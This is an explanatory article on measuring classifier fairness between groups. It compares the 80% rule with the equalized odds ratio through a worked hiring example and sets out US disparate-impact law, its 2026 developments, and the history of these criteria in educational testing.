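# The equalized odds ratio and the 80% rule as measures of a classifier's fairness between groups

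## What the two measures compare

The 80% rule and the equalized odds ratio are two ways to check whether a classifier treats groups of people alike. A classifier is a procedure, usually a program that has learned from past cases, that sorts people into classes. For example, an employer's software may shortlist some applicants and reject others. The 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, compares the share of each group that gets the good result, such as a place on the shortlist. The equalized odds ratio makes that comparison separately among people recorded as qualified and among people recorded as unqualified.

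The 80% rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines for US employers, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the ratio behind it as a general convention in fairness research. Equalized odds comes from computer science. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* after objecting that equal acceptance rates do not ensure fairness.

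### Decisions, labels and groups

A binary classifier outputs yes or no. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, a typical program first turns its data on a person into a score and then applies a threshold. One of the chapter's examples calculates body mass index from height and weight and classes everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. Moving the threshold changes who gets which result even though nobody's score has changed. Both fairness measures use only the final yes or no, so an audit figure holds only for the threshold in use at the time of the audit.

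The favourable decision, or selection, is the output that the person wants, such as a place on the shortlist or an approved loan. Programmers usually code it as 1 and call it "positive", but in machine learning the positive class is whatever the model is supposed to identify. The Alan Turing Institute warns in its teaching material on fairness that readers confuse this with "good". In its example, the positive class is the patients who have a disease. Similarly, a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend has reoffending as its positive class, although defendants want the opposite prediction. An auditor therefore has to establish at the start which output people want, however the programmers coded it.

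The label is the outcome recorded as the truth about a person, such as whether a borrower repaid or an applicant was qualified. Other writers call it the target, the ground truth, the true value or the actual outcome. *Classification* also uses "label" for the classifier's own output. An auditor can't know whether a new loan applicant will repay, so they run the classifier on past cases and compare its decisions with the recorded outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, accept a repayment record as objective but are wary of labels that come from past hiring decisions, which may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them.

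Protected groups are the groups that anti-discrimination law covers. For the United States, *Classification* lists race, sex (including sexual orientation), religion, disability status and place of birth. Technical papers call the variable that records the group a "sensitive attribute". The classifier may never receive that variable, but the auditor needs it to measure the results for each group, because leaving it out of the inputs does not make the decisions neutral. Many ordinary facts about a person are weak clues to group membership. Visits to pinterest.com, for instance, had a small correlation with being female when *Classification* was written, and a few dozen such clues together can give a good guess at someone's gender. Dalhousie University's *M57*, a course unit on algorithmic bias, calls removing the variable necessary but far from sufficient, while *Classification* warns that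 removing it can do harm.

### The confusion table

Once each person has a decision and a label, there are four possible cases. For a CV screener they are:

- true positive: a qualified applicant whom the screener shortlists
- false negative: a qualified applicant whom the screener rejects
- false positive: an unqualified applicant whom the screener shortlists
- true negative: an unqualified applicant whom the screener rejects

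"True" and "false" refer to whether the decision agrees with the label, and "positive" and "negative" refer to the decision. A false positive is an error from the employer's point of view but benefits the applicant, while a false negative is an error that disadvantages the applicant.

The counts of the four cases make up a confusion table, and an auditor draws one for each group. Four rates come out of it:

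- Base rate = (true positives + false negatives) ÷ everyone in the group. This is the share of the group whose label is positive.
- Selection rate = (true positives + false positives) ÷ everyone in the group.
- True positive rate (TPR) = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier selects.
- False positive rate (FPR) = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). This is the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier selects.

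All the calculations below use the same invented example. A company receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. According to its records, 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B are qualified. The company tests each of two screeners on all 2,000 applications.

| Group | Label | Applicants | Screener 1 selects | Screener 1 rejects | Screener 2 selects | Screener 2 rejects |
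|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Qualified | 500 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| A | Unqualified | 500 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| B | Qualified | 300 | 240 | 60 | 180 | 120 |
| B | Unqualified | 700 | 70 | 630 | 200 | 500 |

Group B has 300 qualified applicants. Screener 2 shortlists 180 of them, so the 180 in the third row is its number of true positives in that group. The 120 beside it is the number of false negatives, the qualified group B applicants whom Screener 2 rejects.

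The base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. They are the same for both screeners because they depend only on the applicants. Both screeners also have the same TPR (400 ÷ 500, or 80%) and FPR (50 ÷ 500, or 10%) for group A, so any difference between their audits must come from group B.

People often mistake the TPR for precision, also called the positive predictive value, which has the same numerator but a different denominator. Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified. Both screeners shortlist 450 people from group A, of whom 400 are qualified, so precision for that group is 89%, compared with a TPR of 80%. A recruiter judging the quality of the shortlist needs the precision, while a qualified applicant who wants to know their chance of reaching it needs the TPR.

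Both measures compare rates rather than counts because groups seldom have the same size or base rate. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications, 6,000 from experienced workers and 2,000 from young ones. In the bank's data, 2,000 of the experienced workers repaid on time (a base rate of 33%), as did 200 of the young workers (10%). One version of the bank's classifier preselects 1,400 of the experienced repayers and 140 of the young ones, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 70% in both groups even though the counts differ tenfold.

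### What each measure compares and what data it needs

The selection-rate ratio is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. Under the 80% rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The equalized odds ratio is the smaller of two ratios between groups: the lower true positive rate divided by the higher, and the lower false positive rate divided by the higher.

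To calculate the selection-rate ratio, an auditor needs to know only each person's group and the decision made about them. *Common fairness metrics*, in the user guide for Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring fairness, states that "true values are ignored" in this comparison, so the ratio doesn't reflect which of the selected people were qualified. Merging the qualified and unqualified rows in the example leaves 450 of 1,000 people selected in group A and, in group B, 310 of 1,000 with Screener 1 or 380 of 1,000 with Screener 2.

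The 80% rule is popular largely because it needs little data. Bargh and colleagues say that many legal and professional frameworks compare selection rates because reliable labels are scarce. Their examples include an investigation into checks on Dutch students who received government grants, and the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which applies where profiling picks out people for closer scrutiny. The Dutch test takes a slightly different form. It requires a group's share of the people selected to equal its share of the population, so a group with a quarter of the applicants should get a quarter of the places. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to equal selection rates.

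The equalized odds ratio also requires the label, so an auditor needs only each person's group, label and decision. Hardt and colleagues call measures of this kind "oblivious" because they depend only on how often each combination of the three occurs. With two groups there are eight combinations, and the table above gives their counts for each screener. The auditor does not need the CVs or the program's code, so an outsider can calculate the ratio from a company's records. However, Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical counts, and no calculation on the counts can distinguish them.

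A weaker condition, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, requires the same TPR in every group but does not constrain the FPR. For loans, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the chance for people who would default may differ between groups. On the example table, an auditor checking equal opportunity uses only the rows for qualified applicants.

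The two measures count different people, so their results may or may not agree. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports a case where they did. The study compared nine variants of a set of CVs with a reference variant, across five jobs, and counted how often candidates kept their place in the top ten. Each variant kept between 84% and 92% of the places, which is above the 80% threshold, and the check restricted to qualified candidates also found no problem. The paper notes that the two criteria are still formally distinct and need not always agree.

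Auditors report each comparison as either a ratio or a difference. A ratio of 1 means that the groups fare equally and 0 is the worst possible result, whereas a difference of 0 means equality. A value of 0.05 is therefore nearly perfect as a difference but nearly the worst possible as a ratio, and a summary may not state which it is. Some audits use both forms. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, uses a ratio for selection rates and a difference for the true positive rate.

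### Names with two meanings

In US law, "disparate impact" refers to practices that look neutral but burden a protected group without adequate justification, as opposed to disparate treatment, which is intentional. Computer scientists later gave the same name to the selection-rate ratio. The survey by Pessach and Shmueli (2020) uses both senses within a few paragraphs. More disparate impact is worse in the legal sense, but a higher value of the ratio means more fairness. Few people outside the field would guess that a disparate impact of 0.95 is a good result.

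*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) heads its formula with 'Disparate impact (i.e. "80% rule")', which combines a legal doctrine, a ratio and a cut-off for the ratio. Each of these can change independently. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law on workplace discrimination, said in mid-2026 that it plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, which contain the 80% rule. According to a note by the law firm Seyfarth, *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), liability for disparate impact would remain, because it is set out in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Anyone with the counts could also still calculate the ratio.

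"Equal opportunity" has even more meanings. As a moral and political ideal, it concerns people's chances in life, including, on many accounts, the chance to become qualified in the first place. As a metric, it means equal TPRs, which are calculated from the labels people already have. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of Weerts's online course book, describes the metric as only "very loosely inspired" by the ideal. Politicians use the phrase in yet another way. Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", targets disparate-impact liability, as Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) notes. People who all favour equal opportunity can therefore disagree about the same screener even if their calculations are all correct.

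The remaining names are mostly synonyms, which Bargh and colleagues, Pessach and Shmueli, and Fairlearn collect between them:

| What is equal across groups | Usual name | Other names | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Demographic parity | Statistical parity, independence, group fairness, equal acceptance rate, sometimes disparate impact | No |
| TPR and FPR | Equalized odds | Disparate mistreatment, error rate balance, conditional procedure accuracy equality | Yes |
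| TPR only | Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rate | Yes |
| FPR only | Predictive equality | FPR equality | Yes |

Despite its name, the equalized odds ratio divides one rate by another, such as 60% by 80%, and does not use odds in the statistical sense. In statistics, odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a TPR of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. An "odds ratio", common in medical research, divides one such figure by another, so software that returns an odds ratio has calculated a different measure.

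## Calculating the four-fifths ratio and what it means in law

An auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio in four steps:

1. Count the people selected in each group.
2. Divide each count by the number of applicants in that group, which gives the selection rate.
3. Divide each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group.
4. Compare each result with 0.8.

| Screener | Group | Selected | Applicants | Selection rate | Divided by highest rate |
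|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 450 | 1,000 | 45% | 1.00 |
| 1 | B | 310 | 1,000 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 2 | A | 450 | 1,000 | 45% | 1.00 |
| 2 | B | 380 | 1,000 | 38% | 0.84 |

Screener 1 fails at 0.69 and Screener 2 passes at 0.84. Screener 1 would pass if it shortlisted 360 people from group B, 50 more than it does now. It would also pass if it shortlisted 63 fewer people from group A and the same number from group B, because 310 is just over 80% of 387. The ratio measures the gap between the groups, so it can improve without benefiting the group that is behind.

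With more than two groups, the highest rate may belong to a small one. Suppose the company also has 200 applicants from a group C and Screener 2 shortlists 100 of them, or 50%. Group A's ratio is now 0.90 and group B's is 0.76, so Screener 2 fails, although its shortlisting rates for groups A and B have not changed. An auditor who leaves out a small group may therefore pass a screener that would otherwise fail.

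### The 1978 guidelines

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination but left employers unsure whether they could keep using tests that some groups passed more often than others. The federal agencies enforcing the law each wrote their own guidance. In 1978 four of them (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor) agreed on a single text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim trace this history in a law review article, *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

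The rule is in section 1607.4(D) of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will "generally" regard that as evidence of adverse impact, which is the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. If it is more than four-fifths, they generally will not. The rule does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.8.

A finding of adverse impact was expensive for an employer. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, which means producing evidence that it measures something important for the job. The Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence:

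- Criterion-related validity: data showing that results on the procedure predict important elements of work behaviour.
- Content validity: data showing that the procedure is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist.
- Construct validity: data showing that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as leadership, that matters for doing the job well.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" requirements for documenting criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). An employer whose procedure had no adverse impact did not need a validity study. As Raghavan and Kim point out, this gave employers a strong reason to stay above 0.8, whatever the agencies intended the figure to be.

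The agencies described the ratio as a "rule of thumb" and a "practical device" for directing their attention to serious discrepancies in hiring and promotion, and said it was not for resolving individual complaints. Under section 1607.4(D), a ratio above four-fifths can still indicate adverse impact, and a ratio below it may not.

A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. The larger firm has 100 applicants of each sex. The smaller has 10 of each, so it hires three men and two women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have shown a disadvantage to men instead.

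A ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of seven percentage points between two groups of 1,000 applicants, so even the agencies that wrote the rule would not have treated Screener 2's ratio of 0.84 as conclusive.

The remaining exceptions concern who applies. Suppose the company advertises widely among group B and attracts 200 more applicants, of whom Screener 2 shortlists 40. Group B now has 420 people on the shortlist instead of 380, but its selection rate falls from 38% to 35% and the ratio drops to 0.78, below the 0.8 threshold. If the company instead discouraged 200 group B applicants whom the screener would have rejected, group B's selection rate would rise to 47.5%, higher than group A's. Under the Guidelines, special recruiting can excuse a low ratio, and an employer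 that has discouraged applicants cannot rely on a high one. An auditor can't tell from the counts alone which of these happened and has to ask how the company recruited.

### The ratio in a disparate-impact case

Disparate-impact law began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance in those jobs, and both excluded black applicants at a higher rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court nonetheless held that Title VII, the employment section of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance.

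In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Court ruled that a difference in the make-up of a workforce was not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. The Court also left the workers with the burden of proving that the practice had no business justification. Congress moved that burden to the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice. A case now has three steps, which the two screeners illustrate.

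**The claimant shows an impact.** A rejected applicant from group B would identify Screener 1 as the practice and present the selection rates of 31% and 45%. Judges then decide whether the difference is large enough to require an explanation, mostly by using tests of statistical significance such as Fisher's exact test or the chi-squared test. In 1988 the Supreme Court noted that the four-fifths rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and several federal appeals courts have since declined to treat it as decisive. According to Raghavan and Kim, a ratio below 0.8 has sometimes been enough to get a claim past this step, but not always, particularly with small samples. A ratio above 0.8 does not clear the employer. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), nearly all the police officers of both races passed a drug test, so the ratio of pass rates was close to 1, but the appeals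 court still found a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant.

**The employer must justify the practice** by demonstrating that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Qualification matters at this step. The company could show that Screener 1 shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so that group B's lower selection rate comes entirely from its lower base rate. That would be useful evidence, but the company would also have to show that the "qualified" label in its records reflects the ability to do the job. Qualification can also affect the first step if a court limits the comparison to people who meet the job's basic requirements.

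**The claimant offers an alternative.** Even if the employer justifies its practice, the claimant can win by identifying another practice that has less impact and meets the employer's needs equally well, provided the employer refuses to adopt it. Raghavan and Kim report that very few claims succeed this way. Screener 2 has less impact than Screener 1, but it would make a poor alternative because it shortlists 830 people, of whom 580 (70%) are qualified, while Screener 1 shortlists 760, of whom 640 (84%) are qualified.

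The ratio therefore only helps show whether the employer has something to explain. Screener 1 might well survive a lawsuit even though it fails the 80% rule, and Screener 2 might lose one even though it passes. A ratio of 0.69 is not a finding of discrimination, because it leaves out the employer's defence, which deals with whether the rejected people were suitable for the job.

### How the rule entered machine learning

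The rule reached computer science largely through *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), in which Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned it into a property of a data set. They defined a data set as having disparate impact if

Pr(C = YES | X = 0) ÷ Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

where C is the decision, X = 1 marks the majority group and X = 0 marks everyone else. In words, the formula divides the minority's selection rate by the majority's. Nothing in it refers to an employer, a job or a justification.

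Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that the name "disparate impact" already belonged to a body of law and to a court's finding under that law. They call this "epistemic trespassing", which is when people with expertise in one field pass judgment in another where they lack it. In their view, the formula also leaves out the enforcement agency, although the Guidelines describe only what agencies will generally treat as evidence. It replaces selection for jobs with any "positive outcome", merges the various racial and ethnic groups into two, and treats the group with the highest rate as the majority group, though the two can differ.

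The last change can reverse an audit's result. If group A were the majority with a 31% selection rate and group B had a 45% rate, the formula would give 45 ÷ 31 = 1.45, indicating no disparate impact. The Guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest rate, so their ratio would still be 31 ÷ 45 = 0.69. When there are two groups and the minority does worse, as with both screeners, the formula and the Guidelines give the same number, so the arithmetical objection doesn't apply. The objection to the name still applies, because a 0.69 labeled "disparate impact" looks like a legal conclusion.

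Watkins and colleagues add that popular software toolkits have spread the mistake by building the rule in. Toolkits also calculate the ratio differently. IBM's AI Fairness 360 divides the rate of the group the user marks as "unprivileged" by that of the "privileged" group, so the result can exceed 1. Fairlearn by default divides the lowest rate by the highest. An auditor who compares two groups and gets a ratio above 1 should divide 1 by that ratio and compare the result with 0.8.

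Watkins and colleagues replace the formula with a description of the decisions a legal team has to make. To judge whether women are under-represented among firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, the team must first decide whether to compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of all of New York City. It must then choose a statistical test, and accepted tests sometimes give different results. What counts as a justification also depends on the field. In lending, a regulator may ask a bank to show that its model is the least discriminatory of those that meet its business needs. Watkins and colleagues think computer scientists can help produce the statistical evidence, but they call the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding. This claim goes too far, because in some cases courts have accepted a ratio below 0.8 as enough to make an employer justify a practice.

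Raghavan and Kim agree that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test, but they are mainly concerned with how developers use it. Courts examine decisions that an employer has already made about real applicants, while developers use the ratio as a target when building a model. A learning algorithm normally searches for the most accurate model for the data, but some researchers add the condition that the ratio must not fall below 0.8. Commercial developers often do something similar by hand. They train a model and compare selection rates across groups. If they find a significant difference, they remove the inputs that contribute to it and retrain, repeating this until the model passes. A firm may do this in good faith, but Raghavan and Kim point out that it also makes the firm harder to sue, whether or not the model has become fairer.

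They raise several objections to using the ratio as a target:

- It doesn't measure accuracy. A model that picks people at random passes, although it is useless to the employer. Adding labels does not entirely solve this problem, because a random model that picks people at the same rate in every group also satisfies equalized odds.
- The result depends on the test data. A model that passes on applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. In the running example, if the company tested Screener 1 on a group B sample that was half qualified, the screener would select 45% of it and score a perfect 1.00. The same screener scores 0.69 on the real applicants, of whom 30% are qualified. A firm that wants a good result can simply add qualified people to its sample.
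- It is sometimes unclear who the applicants are. If software searches a website's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied. The firm can choose whether to compare those ten with everyone on the site or only with people in the same industry, and its choice may decide the result.
- Many employers do not use a fixed cut-off. Some rank the candidates and interview down the list until they have made an offer. A developer could choose a cut-off at which the selection rates are similar even though one group's members fill the top of the ranking.

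The problem with test data applies to any audit that developers run before deploying a model, including one based on equalized odds, so a summary should always include the source of the data.

Raghavan and Kim still want to keep comparisons of selection rates, for three reasons. First, once a firm is using a model, it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so nobody can calculate the true positive rate, which equalized odds requires, for all the applicants. Selection rates are available for everyone. Second, biased labels don't affect selection rates. If a firm has discriminated in the past and uses its old hiring decisions as labels, a comparison based on those labels will count the discrimination as correct. Third, comparing selection rates gives firms a reason to look for better models. Several models often have similar accuracy but quite different gaps between groups,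 and a firm that never measures the gaps has no reason to prefer one to another.

For audits before a model goes into use, they would add three measurements that require labels:

- predictive validity, which is how accurate the model is overall;
- differential validity, which is how accurate it is for each group;
- subgroup calibration, which is whether people with the same score turn out equally well in every group.

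They would also require firms to record how they chose the data and labels. They would not let passing an audit protect a firm from a later lawsuit, because that protection would reward firms for manipulating the audit.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The US government now opposes disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the rule. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional.

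The opinion criticizes the validation requirements and separate rules that encouraged affirmative action, but it does not discuss the four-fifths ratio. Its central argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong enough evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

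The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks would count as job-related unless the claimant showed otherwise. *Griggs* is an awkward precedent for this reading, since the lower courts in that case had found no intent to discriminate. The Office responds that the risk of intentional discrimination was at least serious, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race. If the courts accepted this reading, they would still look at selection rates, but an employer who failed the 80% rule would rarely lose.

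So far this is the government's position and not a court ruling. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII, and applicants can still bring their own claims under federal or state law. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, acted on the opinion with a July 31 rule that removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The law firm NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects little practical effect on private employers.

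The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) withdrew its affirmative-action guidelines on July 6, 2026, but it has not got as far with the Uniform Guidelines. It listed them for rescission in its regulatory agenda, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed out was a statement of intent and did not change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review by October. The commission had apparently not published a final rule by early December, so anyone who relies on section 1607.4(D) should check the Federal Register first. Rescission would remove the official source of the 0.8 threshold, but courts already prefer significance tests.

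Some local rules require the ratio independently of the federal guidelines. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including an "impact ratio" for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category, as in the four steps above. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample.

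The city sets no minimum ratio. The company in the example could publish a ratio of 0.69 for Screener 1 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a claim under Title VII. Publishing 0.84 for Screener 2 would not protect the company from being sued, because Local Law 144 does not prevent lawsuits over audited tools.

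## The equal-opportunity problem and the argument for conditioning on qualification

Screener 2 passes the 80% rule with a ratio of 0.84, but it shortlists 80% of qualified applicants in group A (400 of 500) and only 60% in group B (180 of 300). At group A's rate, it would shortlist 240 qualified applicants from group B, 60 more than it does.

The selection-rate ratio misses this because Screener 2 makes up for the missing qualified applicants with unqualified ones. It shortlists 200 of the 700 unqualified applicants in group B (29%) and 50 of the 500 in group A (10%). Compared with Screener 1, it shortlists 60 fewer qualified people from group B and 130 more unqualified ones. The net increase of 70 is enough for Screener 2 to pass the 80% rule, which Screener 1 fails.

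The equal-opportunity problem is that a classifier can pass a selection-rate test while qualified members of one group have a worse chance of being selected than qualified members of another. In the worst case, a screener could reject all 300 qualified applicants in group B, shortlist 361 unqualified ones and still pass, with a ratio just above 0.8.

The problem can arise without bad intentions. Hardt and colleagues point out that it can happen when a program has few past cases from one group to learn from. The program then recognizes good candidates in the familiar group but does little better than guess in the other. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which Hardt wrote with Cynthia Dwork and others, gives a similar example with human decision-makers. An organization that doesn't know a minority group's culture looks for talent among economics students, although the group's most talented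 members study something else. The organization can select the same share of both groups and still choose the wrong people from the minority group.

### Careless selection and bad track records

In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The second group's recruits then perform worse on average, which makes people from that group look like worse workers in the company's records.

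Screener 2 would have this effect. If the company hired everyone on the shortlist, 89% of the recruits from group A would be qualified, but only 47% of those from group B (180 of 380). A manager would not see in those figures the 120 qualified people from group B whom the screener rejected. With Screener 1, 77% of the recruits from group B would be qualified. That is still below 89% because fewer of the group's applicants were qualified, but Screener 1 has not added to the difference.

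Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare this to the "glass cliff". Struggling firms are more likely than others to appoint women and people of colour as chief executive, and tend to replace them with white men if the firm then does badly. A hostile employer could also deliberately hire unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later. *Fairness Through Awareness* calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. According to the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), employers can game several fairness measures, but equal selection rates are particularly easy to game because picking members of a group at random is enough.

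### A perfect screener can fail the 80% rule

Suppose a third screener makes no mistakes. It shortlists all 500 qualified applicants in group A, all 300 in group B and nobody else. Its selection rates are 50% and 30%, so its ratio is 0.6 and it fails the 80% rule. To reach 0.8, it would have to add 100 unqualified people from group B or reject 125 qualified people from group A.

A perfect classifier's selection-rate ratio equals the ratio of the groups' base rates, so whether it passes the 80% rule depends entirely on who applied. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because a classifier that matches the actual outcome "can hardly be considered discriminatory". A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, since it has a true positive rate (TPR) of 100% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0% in every group.

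The majority group can have the lower selection rate. Google's *Fairness*, part of an online course on machine learning, describes a college considering 80 majority candidates, 35 of them qualified, and 20 minority candidates, 15 of them qualified. Its model accepts 14 majority and 6 minority candidates, all of them qualified. The model accepts 40% of the qualified candidates in each group, but its overall acceptance rates are 17.5% for the majority and 30% for the minority, a ratio of 0.58.

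The perfect-screener objection is a good reason not to build a model to meet the 0.8 threshold, because meeting it would mean making a perfect model worse. The objection matters less in a lawsuit, where an employer with a perfect screener would have an excellent justification for using it.

### The argument for using the label

Hardt and colleagues conclude from these two faults that a fairness test should take the label into account. Set out in steps, their argument is:

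1. A selector may treat people differently because of their qualifications, but not because of their group.
2. The label records who is qualified.
3. A selection-rate test ignores the label. A classifier can therefore pass while giving equally qualified people unequal chances, as Screener 2 does, or fail while selecting exactly the qualified people.
4. Therefore, a fairness test should compare the selection rates of people who have the same label.

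Applying the conclusion to both labels gives equalized odds, and applying it only to the positive label gives equal opportunity. The third premise is arithmetic and most people accept some version of the first, so the argument depends mainly on the second. If the label does not record qualification, two people with the same label may not have an equal claim to the job, and a screener that predicts the label perfectly only reproduces the company's records, including any prejudice in them. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be unreliable or biased, and present their measure as a way to find problems that need investigation, not as proof that a classifier is fair or unfair.

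The second premise can also fail when the decision itself changes the label. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) gives an example in which a classifier predicts which inmates will reoffend. Detention makes some inmates unqualified, and the classifier detains a larger share of these inmates in the minority group than in the majority group. The inmates it harms no longer count as qualified, so the TPRs are equal and the classifier satisfies equal opportunity through a self-fulfilling prophecy. The paper solves this by defining qualification in a way that does not depend on the classifier's decision. An employer would face the same problem if it trained only the people it shortlisted and later recorded who could do the job.

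Equal opportunity can miss differences in treatment even when the qualification label is accurate. Suppose half of the 300 qualified applicants in group B are women. A screener that shortlisted all 150 men and 90 of the women would reach 240, or 80%, the same as in group A. It would satisfy equal opportunity between the groups, even though qualified women in group B had only a 60% chance. A yes-or-no label also does not distinguish outstanding applicants from barely qualified ones, so a company could choose the strongest qualified applicants from one group and the weakest from the other without changing either TPR.

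### The same idea in educational testing

The argument for conditioning on qualification predates its use in machine learning. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in education and employment tried to define when a test was unfair to a group. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found that several of these definitions match those now used for classifiers. In 1973 Nancy Cole, a researcher at the American College Testing Program, proposed the condition that Hardt and colleagues later called equal opportunity, and gave it almost the same name.

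The usual method at the time was to predict each applicant's later performance from a test score and admit those with the highest predictions. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, objected that this method penalizes a group whose performance the test predicts poorly. When a test reveals little about a group, few of its members get a high predicted score, even if many of them would succeed. Cole thought that applicants should not pay for the institution's failure to find a good test. Her "equal opportunity model" requires that

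Pr₁(X > X₁ | Y > Yₚ) = Pr₂(X > X₂ | Y > Yₚ)

where X is the test score, X₁ and X₂ are the cut-off scores for the two groups, Y is later performance and Yₚ is the lowest satisfactory performance. In words, people who would succeed must have the same chance of selection in both groups.

Cole calculated the effect for 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. In one case, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, but the minority group has lower average scores. Admitting the applicants with the highest predictions takes 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority group. Selecting under Cole's condition takes 16.4% and about 21%, and applicants who would succeed have a 32% chance of admission in either group. The condition also seems to reduce the success rate among admitted applicants only modestly. In the two cases with the largest drop, 81%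 and 75% of those admitted would succeed, compared with 88% and 81% under a method that admits everyone above a fixed chance of success.

Cole presented her model as a refinement of a proposal by Robert Thorndike, who wanted the number selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. The problem with Screener 2 doesn't show up under Thorndike's condition, which is based on everyone selected, qualified or not. Screener 2 shortlists 450 people from group A, which has 500 qualified applicants, and 380 from group B, which has 300, so by Thorndike's measure it favours group B.

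In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered requiring both equal TPRs and equal rates of correct rejection, which is the same as equalized odds. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on such definitions then largely stopped. The definitions conflicted with each other, and several researchers had concluded that choosing between them was a question of values that statistics could not settle. Cole wrote in 2001 that the results had been "ultimately disappointing".

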